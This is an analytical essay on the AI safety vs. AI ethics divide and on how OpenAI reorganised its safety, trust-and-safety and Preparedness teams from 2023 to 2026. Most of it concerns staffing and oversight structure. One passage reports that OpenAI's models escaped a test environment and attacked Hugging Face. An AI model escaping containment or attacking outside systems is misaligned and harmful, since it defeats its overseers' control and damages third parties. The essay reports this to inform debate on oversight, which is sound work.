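Swoboda and colleagues rely in several places on an analysis of what happened to policy, web searches, grants and the social media followings of AI ethics advocates in 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety camp. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Several ethics advocates gained followers faster after the spring of 2023 than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. The best evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms was Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three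 of the four roundtables on risks dealt with matters related to existential risk. The organisers defended this by saying that other international bodies were already handling present harms.

The author also used Google searches to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in other topics. For most topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright was the main exception, with searches about 0.3 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk. Searches for "AI ethics" showed a smaller drop. These estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI drives searches for both topics, which the author admitted is unrealistic. A big lawsuit, for instance, might increase news coverage of copyright and reduce coverage of extinction, which could produce a negative estimate even if interest in existential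 risk had not reduced interest in copyright.

The grants are weak evidence too. Foundations take months to decide, so some awards from August 2023 may reflect choices made before the letters. ChatGPT also raised interest in AI generally, and funding for ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The data make a collapse in funding for work on present harms implausible, but they can't rule out slower growth.

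### How separate the two research communities are

Researchers would have less reason to compete for attention if they worked on both safety and ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled each by its keywords. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties fall within one group or the other.

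The 83.1% figure is unclear because 51% of authors with two or more papers had published on both subjects, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted those authors' ties. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties are with their own group. For every 100 ties between the groups, that implies about 277 ties among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors. Internal ties therefore make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, with no third group for authors who published on both subjects.

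But the paper's purely safety and purely ethics authors can never have written a paper together, because each has written only on their own subject. The ties between the groups must therefore involve authors who have written on both subjects and whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. The 83.1% almost certainly includes many such authors, although the paper describes it as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on one subject.

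The labels also inflate the figure, because co-writing a safety paper makes both authors more likely to be labeled safety researchers, whatever they think of the other camp.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the communities. Their results give a figure for authors instead, with 88.1% of the shortest routes between the groups running through the best-connected 5%. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so the dependence on a few people is mostly a feature of the whole network and has little to do with a feud. They found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were, so on this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each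 other.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. Some gap between the communities probably exists, but it may well be smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests. They also didn't try to determine whether either community takes resources from the other.

### Why this is not OpenAI's internal division

OpenAI's trust and safety staff deal with harms that are happening now, such as fraud and harassment, and AI ethics is also concerned with present harms. But the staff enforce the company's rules on its users, while much AI ethics work criticises the company. The division between trust and safety and alignment research at OpenAI therefore doesn't match the division between AI ethics and AI safety.

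Trust and safety staff and AI ethics researchers ask different questions about a hate-speech filter. The staff want to know whether a customer's text breaks the rule and what to do about the account. An ethics researcher may ask who wrote the rule, whose writing trained the model, and what the people who labelled the hateful examples were paid. Gebru and colleagues listed workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems among the people most affected by AI. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, by Williams, Miceli and Gebru, puts support for workers organising across borders at the centre of ethical AI. A trust and safety team can close a scammer's account, but it cannot make its employer disclose training data or give up market share.

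AI safety and AI ethics do overlap. The early OpenAI classifier's bias against the words "black women" was a typical AI ethics problem, and the people who worked on that problem were building an enforcement tool. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) treats protecting users' wellbeing as a reason for AI companies to invest in trust and safety, and notes that their trust and safety teams are smaller than those at social media companies.

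Enforcement also overlaps with AI safety. Swoboda and colleagues count the misuse of AI to make biological weapons as one of the two main routes to extinction, so someone who blocks a user seeking help with a pathogen is working on existential risk. The job fits poorly in either camp. Roytburg and Miller list the keywords "content moderation" and "hate speech" under ethics, and "AI misuse" and "safety filters" under safety, though one enforcement team may handle all four.

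Alignment research doesn't belong wholly to one side either, since InstructGPT also reduced present harms.

A company could therefore cut its trust and safety staff without caring about extinction, or expand its alignment team without moving anyone out of enforcement. Finding out whether existential-risk work displaced other work inside OpenAI would require data on the company's hiring and spending, and none of these studies measured staffing at any company.

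## How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Figures on hiring and spending for OpenAI's safety work are scarce, so outsiders have mostly judged the company's priorities by which teams it set up and closed. It set up and closed many teams between 2023 and 2026. Team names are an imperfect guide, though, because people often continue similar work after their team closes.

### A new team and a vacancy, July 2023

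On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023).

As in OpenAI's earlier research on scalable alignment, the Superalignment team was preparing for models whose work people can't reliably judge. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the alignment research. The team would use AI systems to help evaluate answers, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside models. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its checks caught them.

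The announcement left many risks to other teams, including misuse, disinformation, bias and discrimination, economic disruption, and addiction or overreliance. OpenAI said the new team's work added to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer. Leike said most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). So Superalignment began largely as an expansion of alignment research under a new name, and there is no sign that OpenAI staffed it with people from enforcement.

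OpenAI also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's capacity grew tenfold, a fifth of the old total would be 2% of the new one. The wording doesn't make clear whether the team would have that share throughout the four years or use it up gradually.

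About two weeks later, Dave Willner stepped down as head of trust and safety, though nothing except the timing connects his exit with Superalignment. He wrote that OpenAI was in a "high-intensity phase" and that his young children were too, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily and that Willner agreed to advise until the end of the year. OpenAI told The Verge that it wanted a successor with technical skills (*OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*).

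### Did OpenAI split its trust and safety team?

The company apparently gave up its search for that successor quietly, in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive following his brief removal by the board, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (The Information, December 2023). Woo reported that some developers had complained that the trust and safety team vetted their products slowly.

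The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) described a division into three groups. Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of models, Superalignment would align systems smarter than humans, and Preparedness would assess the dangers of new models.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have divided the people who caught spammers among these three groups, as the word "split" suggests. Superalignment had existed for five months and consisted largely of alignment researchers. OpenAI had announced Preparedness in October to test whether its most advanced models could cause severe harm. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes how Preparedness rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each type of risk, once before adding safeguards and once after, which staff can do without looking at customers' accounts.

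Safety Systems is therefore the only one of the three that plausibly inherited much of the enforcement work, and OpenAI's job advertisements support this. In an older advertisement, OpenAI described trust and safety as "a small, focused team" inside the Applied AI group. In another, posted after ChatGPT's launch, it mentioned a subteam called Scaled Enforcement, also within Applied AI. Later, OpenAI advertised for an engineer in Safety Systems to build tools that detect and prevent abuse.

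In the later advertisement, OpenAI also said that Safety Systems built on its "practical alignment work and applied safety efforts". Hilton had listed alignment and applied safety as separate teams in 2022, so Safety Systems seems to have combined parts of alignment research and enforcement.

Not all enforcement moved to Safety Systems. In slides on elections from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that staff from its safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy teams investigated potential abuse together. Most likely, the engineers who built detection tools joined Safety Systems while investigators worked in several teams. However, job advertisements show where a company is hiring, not where its existing employees went. They also don't show whether the work suffered from having no single head.

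### Three teams close, 2024 to 2026

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and TRENDS MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* reported that OpenAI had begun dissolving the team weeks earlier and moving its members to other projects. Leike complained publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

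Six people familiar with the team's work then told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised compute. This is more damaging than the pledge's vague wording, because by their account the team received too little compute on any reading of the pledge. They spoke anonymously, but their number and their agreement with Leike's public complaint make their account more credible.

Later in May, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was an odd choice to check whether the company was putting products ahead of safety. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a member of OpenAI's board, became its chair.

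In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned earlier that year, told Fortune that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen by nearly half during the year, from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his estimate depended on whom he counted. OpenAI as a whole was growing fast at the time.

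In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, which he had led. The team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Fortune reported that its economics research passed to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but that Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff would go. Brundage had found it hard to publish all the research he wanted to.

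Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety rules and procedures for the API, then moved to policy research and worked closely with Brundage. She is one of the clearer examples of someone who brought experience of product rules to longer-term work at OpenAI. After the team closed, she concluded that she could pursue safe AI more effectively outside OpenAI.

A third team, Mission Alignment, closed in early 2026. OpenAI had created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and it had seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* exaggerates the team's role by calling it Superalignment's successor. Seven people with that job could hardly have replaced a research team that OpenAI had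 promised a fifth of its compute. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, for *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that the closure was a routine reorganisation and that the other members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

Kolter made a similar point about the earlier closures of Superalignment and AGI Readiness when he testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI. He said other teams were continuing some of the closed teams' research, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The roughly 200 people worked in Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, model policy (which writes the Model Spec) and several investigations teams.

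That is more people than the whole company employed at the end of 2020. But the figure includes staff who build guardrails and investigate accounts, so it doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's figure of 16, which covered a much narrower kind of work. The larger figure also came from a director of a company that was defending itself in court. Working out whether safety work had grown or shrunk relative to the rest of the company would require a count for an earlier year using the same definition, and the company's total headcount in both years.

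### The 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff to influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

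On paper, this brought enforcement and alignment research closer together than in 2022. Safety Systems, which had hired engineers to detect abuse, now reported to the head of alignment. It is unclear whether the investigators moved too.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The timing looked bad because only weeks earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the claim. Engadget understood that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness but that the team was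 otherwise unchanged. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW updated *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) with the denial.

The two accounts agree that senior staff handled separate subjects but differ on whether those people still formed a team. By OpenAI's own account, Preparedness had lost its dedicated head, so the lowest-ranking manager responsible for all three subjects was now Jain, who also ran the rest of Safety Systems.

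The post had changed hands repeatedly. Aleksander Mądry, who set up Preparedness, moved to another research role in 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the job by April 2025. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

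TNW reported that OpenAI slowed development of its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the level OpenAI calls critical. This is some evidence that the testing still worked, but the tests may have begun under the old arrangement, and OpenAI has not said who decided to slow development.

Other senior people who left that summer included Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams who had helped write the 2022 moderation paper. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders, an explanation that wasn't specific to safety (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*).

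### Did present harms lose out?

Some critics think OpenAI neglected the harms its products were already causing. They can cite the lack of a head of trust and safety and two later departures.

Andrea Vallone, who led model policy, announced in autumn 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. Her team worked on how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI had estimated that more than a million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. OpenAI also said that an update had cut undesirable responses in mental health crisis conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Both figures are the company's own, but they show that it was putting real effort into a present harm. OpenAI said it was looking for a replacement, and Vallone's team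 reported to Heidecke in the meantime.

Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in 2026 after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, citing the Financial Times, reports that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. OpenAI says that work on ethics is spread across its teams. That may be true of bias in a classifier, which an engineer can measure and reduce, but it is less clear which team would take up the ethics community's questions about training data and the treatment of labellers. With only one ethicist, OpenAI was not giving those questions much priority even before she left.

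In April 2025 OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It moved this risk from Preparedness to enforcement, relying instead on its terms of service and on monitoring for violations, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. One could defend the change, since persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and how, and a test before release can't reveal much about that. But it meant that OpenAI would usually find a propaganda campaign only after it had started.

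The evidence fits less well with the distraction argument applied inside OpenAI, which would be that work on existential risk took resources from work on present harms. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which both focused on future systems. Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. When Brundage left, he wrote that AI companies in general cut corners both on preventing biased outputs and on preventing catastrophes. If they were right, both kinds of safety work were competing with product launches more than with each other.

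The same people often work on both present and future harms. OpenAI has advertised for model policy staff to work on catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety. Closing or shrinking such a team would weaken protection against both kinds of harm. No public budget shows how much OpenAI spends on each, so the charge that it neglected present harms remains plausible but unproven.

### Separate teams or merged ones

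Critics of the July 2026 merger argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. With a separate team, regulators and staff also know whom to blame if a dangerous model is released, whereas three specialists in different areas can each reasonably say that stopping it was somebody else's job.

The argument for merging is that safety staff who arrive just before launch can do little except object. People who work beside a model's developers can change how it is trained, and they hear sooner when it behaves strangely. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that security departments elsewhere have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

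The Superalignment team had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public promise of compute, but by most accounts it still couldn't get the compute. Its experience is a warning against relying on separation alone, because a team that has to ask the product side for resources is not very independent.

The best arrangement probably differs by task. Researchers training a model not to deceive users need to work closely with the others training it. Enforcement staff need quick access to product engineers, and to alignment researchers for problems that a ban can't fix. But whoever decides whether a model is too dangerous to release should not also be responsible for releasing it on time. Glaese's combined job is therefore reasonable for the first two tasks, but worrying where it covers release decisions.

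OpenAI's board can supply some of the missing independence. Kolter's committee has the authority to delay a release. In 2026 Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had warned against confusing alignment with content rules, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. But directors depend on employees to tell them what the tests found, and employees will find that harder when nobody below the head of safety is responsible for the full set of catastrophic risks.
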